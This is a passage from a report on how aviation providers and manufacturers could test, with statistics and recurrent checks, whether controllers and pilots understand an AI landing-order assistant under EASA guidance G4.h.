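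Even results from experienced controllers may not apply to other kinds of air traffic control. ARTIMATION, MAHALO and the second TAPAS exercise all dealt with conflicts between en-route aircraft, which controllers can often detect several minutes ahead. Cartocci and colleagues warn that approach and tower controllers may need different explanations, and suggest that simple visual cues might suit a busy tower better than a full heat map. The maker of a landing-order assistant could reuse these studies' methods but would have to collect its own results.

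## How much evidence a judgement needs

The number of results the maker of the landing-order assistant has to collect depends on what it wants to conclude from them. Suppose 60 controllers each judge ten landing orders, one of which relies on an old wind reading. If 45 of them accept that order, something is wrong with the display, the explanation or the training, whoever the controllers are. But ten answers are too few to show much about one controller who got seven right.

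An assessor can judge either the design (whether representative users can understand it) or an individual (whether that person understands it well enough to work with it). EASA's wording in G4.h, "assess the end users", fits both, and the assessor can use the same tests for each.

| | Judging the design | Judging one person |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Many users, who may each see only a few cases | Many cases for the same user |
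| Pass mark | The share of users who recognise each important fault | A score that experts set in advance |
| If the result is poor | Change the display, the explanation, the procedures or the training course | Train the person further, or have them work without the assistant |
| If a poor result goes unnoticed | The same misunderstanding reaches every airport that buys the system | One controller may miss faults that colleagues would catch |

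### How EASA judges a cockpit

EASA already has a standard for large aeroplanes on whether a design suits its users, CS 25.1302, the text of which is included in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Cockpit equipment must allow trained, qualified crew members to do their tasks safely. They must have the controls and information they need in a clear and usable form, and be able to manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. The equipment's behaviour must also be "predictable and unambiguous". In its older guidance, EASA took this to mean that a qualified crew "can know what the system is doing and why", which is close to G4.h. EASA excluded the system's internal logic, much of which a crew doesn't need to know.

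The newer guidance in EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28* describes how to test a design. The manufacturer puts crew members who represent the future users through realistic flights, often in a simulator, with events such as a system failure that are likely to cause errors or misunderstandings. It trains them beforehand to largely rule out lack of training as a cause of their mistakes, but doesn't tell them what will go wrong. It must tell them that it is assessing the flight deck, not the pilot. Observers record hesitation and unexpected strategies as well as errors, and afterwards ask the crew members what they were thinking.

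Here EASA never accepts questionnaires alone, because crews "are not necessarily aware of all their errors". Its rationale for G4.h gives no reason for distrusting surveys.

EASA usually accepts three to five crew members for a series of tests, and never just one, because people differ too much. CATA, a group of the EU, US, Canadian and Brazilian certification authorities, treats three to five crews as the minimum and recommends as many as practicable. After the 737 MAX accidents, GAMA, a manufacturers' association, wrote more detailed advice. Its *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) suggests more than three crews for features that are very novel, complex or closely linked to other systems. It recommends including some pilots with close to the minimum flight hours and some with more than 3,000, and leaving out test pilots who helped develop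 the design or the scenarios.

The samples are small because the main purpose is to find problems. EASA does not consider it feasible to set criteria for how often errors may occur in these tests. If nobody makes an error, the scenarios may have been too easy. Errors may be caused by the design, poor training or an unrealistically hard scenario. The manufacturer therefore analyses each error, including whether anyone noticed it and recovered, and may change the design and test it again. A single test at the end of development is generally not enough.

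This approach works well for common problems. If a display misleads 30 percent of pilots, the chance that it misleads at least one of five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Testing five pilots would almost certainly have revealed the problem in Sarter and Woods's study, where 16 of 20 pilots left out an autothrottle step. But if a display misleads only 5 percent of pilots, the chance of seeing the problem falls to 23 percent.

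### The gap in air traffic management

CS 25.1302 covers only equipment that flight crews use in the cockpit, so it does not apply to the landing-order assistant. In Issue 2, EASA concludes that it has no existing requirement covering all of air traffic management to which it could add human-factors requirements for AI. The main regulation, (EU) 2017/373, covers fatigue, stress, rostering and psychoactive substances, but it does not require anyone to consider human factors when designing equipment or introducing new technology.

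The regulation does require a safety assessment that covers the people affected when a provider changes its systems. A provider could use it to examine what happens if controllers misread the assistant. However, EASA points out that the assessment covers people from a safety perspective, not necessarily a human-factors one. The provider might conclude that a misreading would be dangerous without studying how likely the display is to cause one.

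The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), a report from an EU-funded project, gives the same regulation a broader scope that includes human factors integration and usability. EASA's reading seems safer to rely on, because it distinguishes duties about staff from duties about equipment. The SafeTeam report also found that national authorities have no dedicated certification route for purely advisory tools that forecast how complex traffic will be. The air navigation service provider would have to validate such a tool under its own safety management system. If the same applied to the landing-order assistant, the provider would have to decide how much evidence of comprehension is enough.

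There is no rule, so EASA refers applicants to existing methods, including the Human Performance Assessment Process from SESAR, the EU's air traffic management research programme. EGHD (2022), a paper by an EU expert group on the human side of air traffic management, also lists it as a relevant method. The process has four steps. First, the developers describe the new concept and how it changes people's work. Second, they identify the effects on people that need study. Third, they run the studies and improve the concept. Fourth, they collect the findings and decide whether the concept is ready for the next stage of development.

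SESAR organises the process around "arguments", which are statements about people that developers must support with evidence. The arguments cover people's roles, their interaction with the system, teams and communication, and the transition to the new way of working, including training and staffing. For each argument, SESAR sets out what evidence would be enough and which activities could produce it. For the landing-order assistant, one argument might be that controllers can tell when a proposed order is unsound. The evidence would be how often they rejected orders with planted errors and accepted sound ones, and the activity would be a simulator session.

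Developers have used the process on tools for controllers. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 10.02A SPR/INTEROP-OSED for V3* (2019) applies it to improved ways of keeping aircraft apart, and sets out the assessment plan, results, newly identified issues and resulting recommendations.

It is a reasonable substitute for CS 25.1302 because it makes developers state their assumptions about people before testing those assumptions. An assumption like Boeing's, that pilots would readily recognise and counter MCAS, would benefit from being stated and tested this way. But "controllers can tell when an order is unsound" is still vague until someone decides how many controllers have to succeed.

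### Showing that most users recognise a fault

Suppose the maker wants to show that at least 95 percent of controllers would reject an order based on an old wind reading. It tests ten controllers, and all ten reject the order. This is weak evidence, because the same result would occur 60 percent of the time if the true share were exactly 95 percent, and 35 percent of the time if it were only 90 percent.

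In general, if a share p of all users would recognise a fault, the chance that n randomly chosen users all recognise it is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. To have 95 percent confidence that the true share is at least p, the assessor needs a sample so large that a run without a miss would happen at most 5 percent of the time if the share were no higher than p:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

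For p = 0.95, this gives 2.996 ÷ 0.0513, or 58.4, so the assessor needs 59 users. If the assessor is willing to allow one miss, the calculation also has to include the chance of exactly one:

pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Share of users to be shown, with 95% confidence | Users needed if nobody misses the fault | Users needed if one person misses it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
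| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Allowing a miss requires more users but makes a good design more likely to pass. If 99 percent of controllers would recognise the fault, the design has only a 55 percent chance of passing a test with 59 users and no misses allowed. With 93 users and one miss allowed, its chance rises to 76 percent. The assessor has to choose the rule before testing, because adding users after a disappointing result makes it easier for a poor design to pass.

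These numbers are far larger than those in the usual simulator trial. If all five users in a trial recognise the fault, that shows only that at least 55 percent of all users would. A perfect result from the 12 instructors in Durso and colleagues' study would have raised that figure to 78 percent, and one from the 32 controllers in MAHALO to 91 percent. A trial with three to five crews can reveal a problem with a design, but it cannot show that nearly everyone will cope with the design.

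The formula gives a number of people, so an assessor can't reach 59 by showing five old wind readings to each of 12 controllers. A controller who doesn't know that the assistant uses the wind may miss all five. The sample also has to represent the people who will use the system, so an assessor can't rely on 59 volunteers who are enthusiastic about AI.

A provider that only wants to know about its own staff can test fewer people. If it employs 60 controllers and tests 31 chosen at random, and all 31 recognise the fault, it can be 95 percent confident that at least 57 of the 60 would recognise it under the same conditions. The smaller sample is enough because it covers more than half of the group. The manufacturer can't use this method for controllers at airports that have not bought the assistant yet.

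Even a perfect result from 59 users would not show how many faults controllers catch at work, since people look harder for errors in a simulator. EASA's reluctance to set error rates is therefore reasonable for a whole cockpit, where crews can go wrong in many ways, but less so for a few specific faults that a safety case relies on users to catch. For these, the manufacturer could run the usual small trials until they stop revealing problems, then show the final design to 59 users in short recorded scenes. Each scene might take five minutes, so this would cost much less than 59 full simulator sessions.

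### Setting a pass mark for one person

An assessor who judges individuals needs a pass mark that separates those who understand the assistant well enough from those who don't. A round number such as 80 percent is hard to defend, because the same person would score higher on an easy test than on a difficult one. The Angoff method sets the pass mark according to the test's difficulty.

Several experts imagine a controller who is only just competent to work with the assistant. For each question, they independently estimate the chance that this controller would answer correctly. Adding up one expert's estimates gives the score that the expert would expect from such a controller, and the pass mark is the average across the experts. This example has three experts and five landing orders:

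| The controller has to recognise that | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A light aircraft is too close behind a heavy one | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The order ignores a sick passenger | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The wind reading is old | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A surprising swap is sound | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The order leaves out an aircraft that abandoned its landing | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
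| Expected score out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.30 | 3.70 |

The pass mark is 3.7 out of 5, or 74 percent. Expert A alone would have set it at 80 percent and Expert C at 66 percent, so the result depends on who is on the panel. Panels usually discuss their largest disagreements, look at how real candidates did and then revise their estimates. This is difficult with a new AI system, because nobody has yet seen many controllers who are barely competent to use it. The experts may also share a wrong idea about the assistant.

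Another weakness of a total score is that, on a longer test with the same pass mark, a controller could miss every old wind reading and still pass by doing well on the other questions. The assessor can prevent this by requiring everyone who passes to recognise the most dangerous faults.

### Agreement between examiners

Some answers need an examiner's judgement, such as a controller's reason for rejecting an order. If two examiners often disagree about the same answer, whether a controller passes depends partly on who marks it. The simplest check is to have both examiners mark the same answers and count how often they agree, but they would agree fairly often even if they marked at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

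κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two examiners mark 50 explanations as adequate or inadequate. They agree on 40 of them, or 80 percent, in each of these cases:

| | Mixed group of answers | Mostly good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it adequate | 30 | 40 |
| Only the first examiner marks it adequate | 6 | 5 |
| Only the second examiner marks it adequate | 4 | 5 |
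| Both mark it inadequate | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | −0.11 |

With the mixed group, the first examiner marks 36 answers adequate (72 percent) and the second marks 34 (68 percent). By chance, both would call an answer adequate 0.72 × 0.68 of the time and inadequate 0.28 × 0.32 of the time, so their expected chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

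With the mostly good answers, the two examiners each mark five as inadequate, but never the same one. They agree on 80 percent of the answers, yet have no common idea of what a bad answer looks like. This could easily happen with experienced controllers, most of whom will give good answers. The provider should therefore include enough weak answers in the check and have the examiners discuss the ones they marked differently. Even examiners who agree can be wrong, for example if both learned the same false explanation.

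### Why ten questions are not enough

Even with a well-chosen pass mark and consistent examiners, a short test often gives the wrong verdict. Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent. One controller would get 70 percent right over a very long test and should fail, while another would get 90 percent right and should pass. The table shows how often chance reverses these results, assuming that the questions are equally hard and each answer is independent of the others:

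| Number of questions | The 70% controller passes | The 90% controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 7% |
| 40 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.1% |

A controller who answers eight out of ten questions correctly could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 44 to 97 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). A ten-question test is still useful, because a score of two is a clear sign of trouble and a trainer can use any wrong answer to decide what to explain. But it would be unfair to take someone off duty because they got seven instead of eight.

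It is even harder to establish that one person reliably catches a particular fault. The formula for users also works here if n counts examples of the fault instead of people. A controller would therefore have to catch 29 old wind readings without a miss to show that they catch at least 90 percent of them. If one order in five were unsound for this reason, the controller would have to judge 145 orders, and by then they would have noticed that the test was about the wind.

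A provider can use fewer questions if it doesn't have to judge everyone after one test. On a 20-question test, it might pass anyone with 18 or more, offer training to anyone with 12 or fewer, and give everyone else another 20 questions. Most of the extra testing goes to the people whose results are unclear. The provider can also combine the scores with an instructor's observations and earlier results. Whatever method it uses, an uncertain result should lead to more practice or another test before anyone's licence is affected.

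### A higher standard where more is at stake

EASA set no threshold in G4.h, and its short descriptions of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 don't show whether either text has one. A single threshold for all of aviation would make little sense, because it would have to suit both a tool that assigns parking stands and one that sends instructions to aircraft.

EASA's expectations for explanations depend on the system's level. In Issue 2, EASA sees no need for special explanations at Level 1A, where AI might improve a traffic display without changing how the crew works. From Level 1B, users need explanations so that they can base decisions on the output. The evidence required that users understand the output could also increase with the level. If the landing-order assistant only recommends an order, the controller has to carry it out and may notice a mistake while doing so, but if a Level 2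 version sent the instructions itself, a mistake would take effect unless the controller stepped in.

The standard should depend on the harm each fault could cause as well as on the system's authority, because an automatic system may do something harmless and a recommendation may be dangerous. In the earlier invented example, the assistant made 120 unsound suggestions a month. Suppose 118 of them would only cause delay, and two would put a light aircraft too close behind a heavy one. If controllers recognised 80 percent of the suggestions that would only cause delay, they would miss about 24 a month, which the provider might accept. At the same rate, they would miss about five of the dangerous ones a year. Recognising 95 percent of the dangerous ones would reduce that to about one a year, which the provider might still find too many.

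The provider could raise the standard for individual controllers by testing them on the dangerous fault several times and requiring them to catch it every time. With three tests, a controller who recognises the fault half the time would pass only 12.5 percent of the time. But one who recognises it 90 percent of the time would fail 27 percent of the time, so the provider would need to offer retests.

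User testing can't supply enough evidence when nearly every controller must recognise a fault. Showing that 99 percent of controllers do so requires testing at least 299, more than many providers employ, and one in a hundred could still miss it. If a missed fault could destroy an aircraft, the manufacturer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the controller, such as software that blocks any sequence that leaves too small a gap behind a heavy aircraft.

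## Repeating the assessment during operations

Even if 59 controllers understand a display in March, they may misunderstand it by September because the manufacturer has installed a new model, an airline has started bringing medium-sized aircraft to the airport, or they have forgotten what they learned about the wind reading. ALTAI's word "continuously", which EASA kept in G4.h, would cover these changes, but without an interval it could mean anything from a daily quiz to an exam every three years.

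### What "continuously" could mean

EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in service, and it told Halldale that it expects new models to arrive through "controlled and documented change processes". A provider can therefore know when the model will change and schedule a test for each new one. Controllers can forget things without anyone noticing, and traffic often changes gradually, so providers need to check for both at regular intervals.

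The rules for controllers already contain the term "continuous assessment". EASA's *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence*, a page of licensing rules and guidance, describes it as an assessor judging a controller's performance during normal duties. Using this method for G4.h would require no separate test, but the assessor would learn little about whether controllers understand the orders. At 40 orders an hour, with one in a hundred unsound, a two-hour observation has a 45 percent chance of containing no unsound order. When a controller accepts a sound order, the assessor can't tell whether they understood it.

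The EU is also changing its legal definition of "assessment" for controllers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025), which mostly applies from January 2029, defines it as "collecting evidence from observable behaviours" to decide whether someone performs well enough. Controllers' ratings of their own understanding would hardly count. EASA reworded G4.h before this definition existed, but its choice of "assess" over "survey" is consistent with the definition. The new rules also require competence assessments to draw on several observations in different contexts, which suits a series of short tests better than a single exam.

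In practice, "continuously" can mean testing at set intervals, retesting after any change that could make the old answers wrong, and looking at records of use between tests.

### Checks that already exist

Aviation professionals already undergo regular checks and training, and adding a few questions or scenarios to these would be cheaper than creating a new test.

| Existing check or training | Interval | Legal basis | What it would have to add |
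|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' operator proficiency check | 6 months | ORO.FC.230, Regulation (EU) No 965/2012 | An unsound recommendation from a system that seems to be working |
| Pilots' evidence-based training | Six modules over 3 years, at least two in any 12 months | ORO.FC.231, same regulation | Scenarios that require knowledge of the AI's limits |
| Pilots' line check, or line evaluation | 12 months (the evaluation can be extended to 2 or 3 years) | ORO.FC.230 and ORO.FC.231 | Questions after the flight about one of the AI's outputs |
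| Controllers' unit competence scheme | Set by the provider, at most 3 years | ATCO.B.020 and ATCO.B.025, Regulation (EU) 2015/340 | Oral questions about the assistant, and simulator scenes with seeded errors |
| Maintenance certifying staff's recurrent training | 2 years | 145.A.35, Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014 | A case in which the AI's prediction is wrong, with a scored diagnosis |

In evidence-based training, which can replace the proficiency checks, instructors assess general competencies such as decision-making instead of marking a fixed list of manoeuvres. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2036* (2020) divides each module into an evaluation phase, in which instructors identify each pilot's training needs, and a training phase. EASA (2021) describes nine competencies, graded from 1 to 5. One is "application of knowledge", which EASA added to the international list, according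 to its *Oversight guidance for the transition to EBT Implementation (Baseline)* (2025). A pilot would demonstrate this competency by rejecting an AI system's suggested diversion airport because they know the system does not account for traffic.

The training's approach to malfunctions suits AI less well. A pilot who can manage one malfunction counts as able to manage others with the same characteristics, such as urgency, complexity or loss of instruments. But a pilot who notices that a recommendation ignores traffic may still miss one based on old weather data, because spotting each requires different knowledge. Some unsound recommendations have none of the listed characteristics. The older style of training has the same gap. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, simulator training should cover all major system failures within three years, but the diversion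 system that recommended Hanover in the Munich experiment was working as designed and so had not failed.

EASA's guidance assumes 48 hours of simulator time per pilot over three years, or eight hours per module. A ten-minute scene with an AI fault would take up about 2 percent of a module. That seems feasible, although the airline would have to drop something else.

Line checks take place on ordinary flights. UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* points out that they also show the operator how useful its training is. Most flights will contain no AI fault, so the checker would have to pick one of the AI's recommendations and ask the crew about it afterwards. Some airlines also run line observation programmes such as the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers watch crews and record their errors anonymously. These programmes may give a more natural picture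 of how pilots use an AI system than line checks do, because pilots cannot fail an observation. EU rules set no interval for them.

The rules for controllers come closest to testing comprehension. A unit endorsement authorises a controller to work in particular sectors or positions, and the unit competence scheme sets out how the provider checks that they are still fit to do so. The provider writes the scheme and the competent authority approves it. If endorsements last longer than 12 months, EASA's guidance calls for extra monitoring. It also recommends oral examinations to check whether the controller knows what to do and "why he/she should be doing it". Assessors may use a simulator or oral questions for conditions they couldn't observe, such as snow clearing. A provider could probably add an unsound landing order to its scheme without waiting for a new rule, because that is just as hard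 to schedule.

Under the 2025 regulation, an assessor who revalidates a controller's endorsement must hold the same endorsement and have used it for at least a year. This ensures local knowledge, but the assessor and the controller probably took the same course on the assistant and may share any wrong ideas the course gave them.

Maintenance has the largest gap. An approved organisation authorises its own certifying staff, who sign that an aircraft is fit to return to service. The rules require recurrent training and six months of relevant experience in each two-year period, but someone can attend a course on an AI system without understanding the system.

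### What records of use can reveal

Between tests, the provider can look at how often controllers override the assistant, ask for explanations or accept orders that later turn out to be unsound. These records cost little, because EASA already expects applicants to log how people use the system. But they are ambiguous, as an invented comparison of two airports shows:

| Per 1,000 proposed orders | Good assistant, attentive controllers | Poor assistant, inattentive controllers |
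|---|---|---|
| Unsound orders | 10 | 50 |
| Unsound orders overridden | 8 | 10 |
| Sound orders overridden | 12 | 10 |
| All overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Unsound orders accepted | 2 | 40 |

Both airports have an override rate of 2 percent, yet controllers at the second accept 20 times as many unsound orders. A high override rate is also ambiguous, since it could result from a poor assistant, careful controllers or controllers who dislike the software.

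Requests for explanation are also hard to interpret. A controller who never asks may understand the assistant well or may have stopped caring, and one who asks often may be confused or thorough. A sudden change in the number of requests is more informative. If requests about one kind of swap triple in the week after an update, somebody should look at that swap and its explanation.

Accepting an unsound landing order is closer to evidence of a problem, but someone has to find out that the order was unsound. A program could compare the assistant's predicted landing times with the actual ones and flag accepted orders that relied on bad estimates. Experienced controllers would then judge the flagged orders using only what their colleague could have known at the time, so that they don't blame the controller for missing a wind change that nobody had reported yet.

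Even a reliable list of such orders would be weak evidence about any one controller. If 60 controllers share the 12,000 monthly suggestions from the earlier example, each receives 200, of which two are unsound. If every controller recognises 60 percent of unsound orders, each has a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) of accepting both. About ten of the 60 would therefore do so in any month, and a manager who called them in for retraining would mostly be reacting to chance.

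The records are most useful for choosing what to test next. If controllers accepted four orders based on old wind readings last month, the provider can include that fault in the next round of tests and ask the controllers for their reasons.

### A cycle for the landing-order assistant

Before first using the assistant on live traffic, each controller takes a baseline assessment, made up of a desk test of prediction and a simulator session with seeded errors. The provider keeps the results to compare with later ones.

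Every two months, each controller completes a ten-minute probe of five short recorded scenes, one of which contains an unsound order. The provider varies the traffic and the fault so that colleagues can't pass on the answers. With 60 controllers, one round yields 60 judgements of unsound orders. If controllers normally catch 80 percent, chance alone can move the result by about ten percentage points either way. A fall to 60 percent would therefore deserve attention if the faults were about equally difficult, but a fall to 75 percent could be due to chance. A provider with 12 controllers would need the manufacturer to combine its results with those of other airports.

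Before installing a new model, the manufacturer can run it and the old one on the same 1,000 recorded traffic situations. If the two models propose different orders in 30 of them, the controllers' retest can use 12 of those 30, and the assessor should separately count the answers that match the old model. A controller who gives many of these is remembering the previous version more than misunderstanding the assistant. If the orders are identical but the explanations have changed, the retest should focus on the explanations.

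When the operational design domain (ODD) changes, staff need a retest on whatever is new, such as the limits that apply when the assistant starts to handle a second runway. A controller returning from a long absence should also take a retest. Unit competence schemes must already set a maximum break from a working position, of no more than 90 days, and a procedure for controllers who exceed it. The provider could add the retest to that procedure.

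An urgent correction shouldn't wait until all 60 controllers have taken a test, because they would keep working with the fault in the meantime. The provider could brief everyone, install the correction and test 15 people in the first week. Controllers will stop taking retests seriously if minor updates require one every fortnight, so the manufacturer could combine these updates into a few releases a year.

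**Response.** The provider and manufacturer should agree in advance what they will do about poor results. They could work through these questions in order:

1. Could the missed fault endanger an aircraft, and do more controllers miss it than the safety assessment allows? If so, the provider withdraws the function, or restricts it to conditions in which the fault can't occur, while it looks for the cause.
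2. Do most of those who missed the fault give the same wrong reason, or do people do worse with the explanation than without it? If so, the manufacturer changes the explanation or the display.
3. Are the misses concentrated among people who took a certain course, or who trained long ago? If so, the provider gives them new training.
4. Do controllers describe the fault correctly afterwards but say they had no time to act on it? If so, the provider changes the procedure, for example by letting them keep the previous order until they have checked the new one.

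After any of these changes, the provider repeats the test with new cases. If controllers still miss a dangerous fault, the function should stay off. Withdrawing it is safe only if controllers can still sequence busy traffic by hand, so the provider also has to keep them in practice.

### Who does what

EASA addresses question G4.h to the applicant, but airlines, air navigation service providers and maintenance organisations run nearly all the existing checks, so the applicant can't answer "yes" without their help.

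The applicant knows the assistant best, so it should define what users have to understand and supply test cases with correct answers. It should also explain how each new model differs from the last, and correct errors in the explanations and the software. Only the applicant can combine results from many airports. The operator should run the tests, train its staff, change its procedures and decide whether to switch the function off. It also has to report problems to the applicant. EASA links such reporting to an objective for organisations, ORG-03, in the ALTAI item on flagging bias and poor performance.

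Aircraft manufacturers already establish operational suitability data, which include training requirements for an aircraft type, and airlines are legally required to build the relevant mandatory elements into their training programmes. A manufacturer could use these data to make every airline's training cover a dangerous limit of the aircraft's AI system. For the landing-order assistant, the provider uses its own safety assessment of the change to determine whether controllers need conversion training, which prepares them for a changed working environment. The assistant's manufacturer can recommend a test, but would probably need a contract to ensure that the provider runs it and shares the results.

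### What pilots, training heads and EASA want

Pilots' organisations want professionals to understand AI systems but say little about how to check that they do. In their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA) call for AI to offer pilots options instead of a single answer, with the reasons for selecting them and the level of confidence in each. They consider AI unsuitable for safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance if it is a "black box", meaning that people cannot understand or trace its decision-making.

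The two organisations also oppose attempts to foster trust in AI "as a branding exercise". They think professionals should trust a system only as much as an accurate understanding of its workings and limits justifies. This is a good reason to test understanding, although the paper proposes training and transparency instead. Offering several options wouldn't ensure understanding either, because a pilot can choose from three airports without knowing that the system ignored traffic at all of them.

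EASA agrees about the purpose of transparency. It told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design are key to ensuring operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. EASA and the European Cockpit Association disagree more about how much authority AI should have. In the same article, the association warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, whereas EASA's Level 2 systems would have some authority.

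In Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, heads of training discussed AI that trains and grades people. They wanted it to explain why an answer was wrong and to keep a logbook of its decisions for users to review later. They also wanted humans to retain authority over critical assessments, and trainees to consent before anyone shared their data. Halldale found that EASA's proposal largely met the demand for explanations but had little on privacy or data sharing. If a provider used AI to mark controllers' spoken answers in comprehension tests, the demands for explanations and data privacy would apply there too. A controller who failed would need to understand the marking system's decision as well as the AI decisions covered by the test.

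### Workload, surveillance and hidden confusion

Ten minutes every two months adds up to an hour a year for each controller, or 60 hours for the whole group, not counting retests. Even this modest amount can be hard to fit into a roster, since the European Commission cites the limited availability of controllers as a reason for its 2025 regulation. A provider should be willing to drop a probe that has found nothing for two years and use the time for a fault that controllers still miss.

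Surveillance is a more serious objection because the same records can be used for safety or discipline. ECA and IFALPA accept flight data monitoring only if the data stay confidential and are used solely for safety monitoring and investigation. They want strict limits on eye tracking, heart-rate monitoring and brain recordings, including voluntary participation and a ban on punitive use. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed a person at any moment. This also protects staff, since a controller accused of ignoring a warning may need to prove that it never appeared.

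People change their behavior when they know their employer is measuring it. If asking for an explanation counts as a sign of weakness, controllers will stop asking. If managers question anyone with an unusual override rate, some controllers will accept AI decisions they doubt to keep their rates close to everyone else's. Both changes would make the records look better but operations less safe.

The incentive to hide confusion is stronger when a licence is at stake. Under EASA's current guidance, a controller who fails any part of a competence assessment should not use the endorsement until they pass. Controllers who doubt that they can work safely must stop and notify the provider immediately, and a provider that learns of such doubts may declare the controller temporarily unable to work. These rules are sensible for illness or exhaustion, but a controller who doesn't understand why the assistant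 keeps putting the turboprops last might reasonably wonder whether that counts as such a doubt, and keep quiet. The manufacturer would then lose one of its best sources of information about the assistant.

Just culture is aviation's usual answer to this problem. Under Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, it means that front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. A controller who misunderstands the assistant because the course explained it badly is clearly protected. However, the regulation's main protections concern occurrence reports, and a test answer may not qualify as one. The provider should therefore agree with its staff in writing how it will use the results.

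The simplest protection is to keep the data used to improve the design separate from the checks on individuals. The manufacturer needs to know that 24 of 60 controllers missed the old wind reading, and what reasons they gave, but not who they were. Existing rules also support separation. EASA's guidance would have providers store assessment results confidentially and give access to the assessor and the person assessed. If the probes were part of the formal assessment, the manufacturer might never see the results that would lead it to correct the display.

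Anonymity has little downside here because the probes are a poor test of individuals. Each controller judges only six unsound orders a year, and someone who normally catches 80 percent of them would miss at least two in about one year out of three. Each controller could still see their own results privately and ask for training. In a unit of 12, colleagues might guess who gave a particular answer, so the manufacturer should publish reasons only after combining them with reasons from other airports.

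The results should not be fully anonymous, because the provider needs to know if an individual cannot recognise a fault that could destroy an aircraft. The provider can test whether people recognise a few such faults in the formal competence assessment, with notice and the right to appeal. A controller who fails only this part and can still sequence traffic safely by hand should be able to work without the assistant until they pass a retest. Many schemes would have to change to allow this, because a fail currently puts the whole endorsement at risk.
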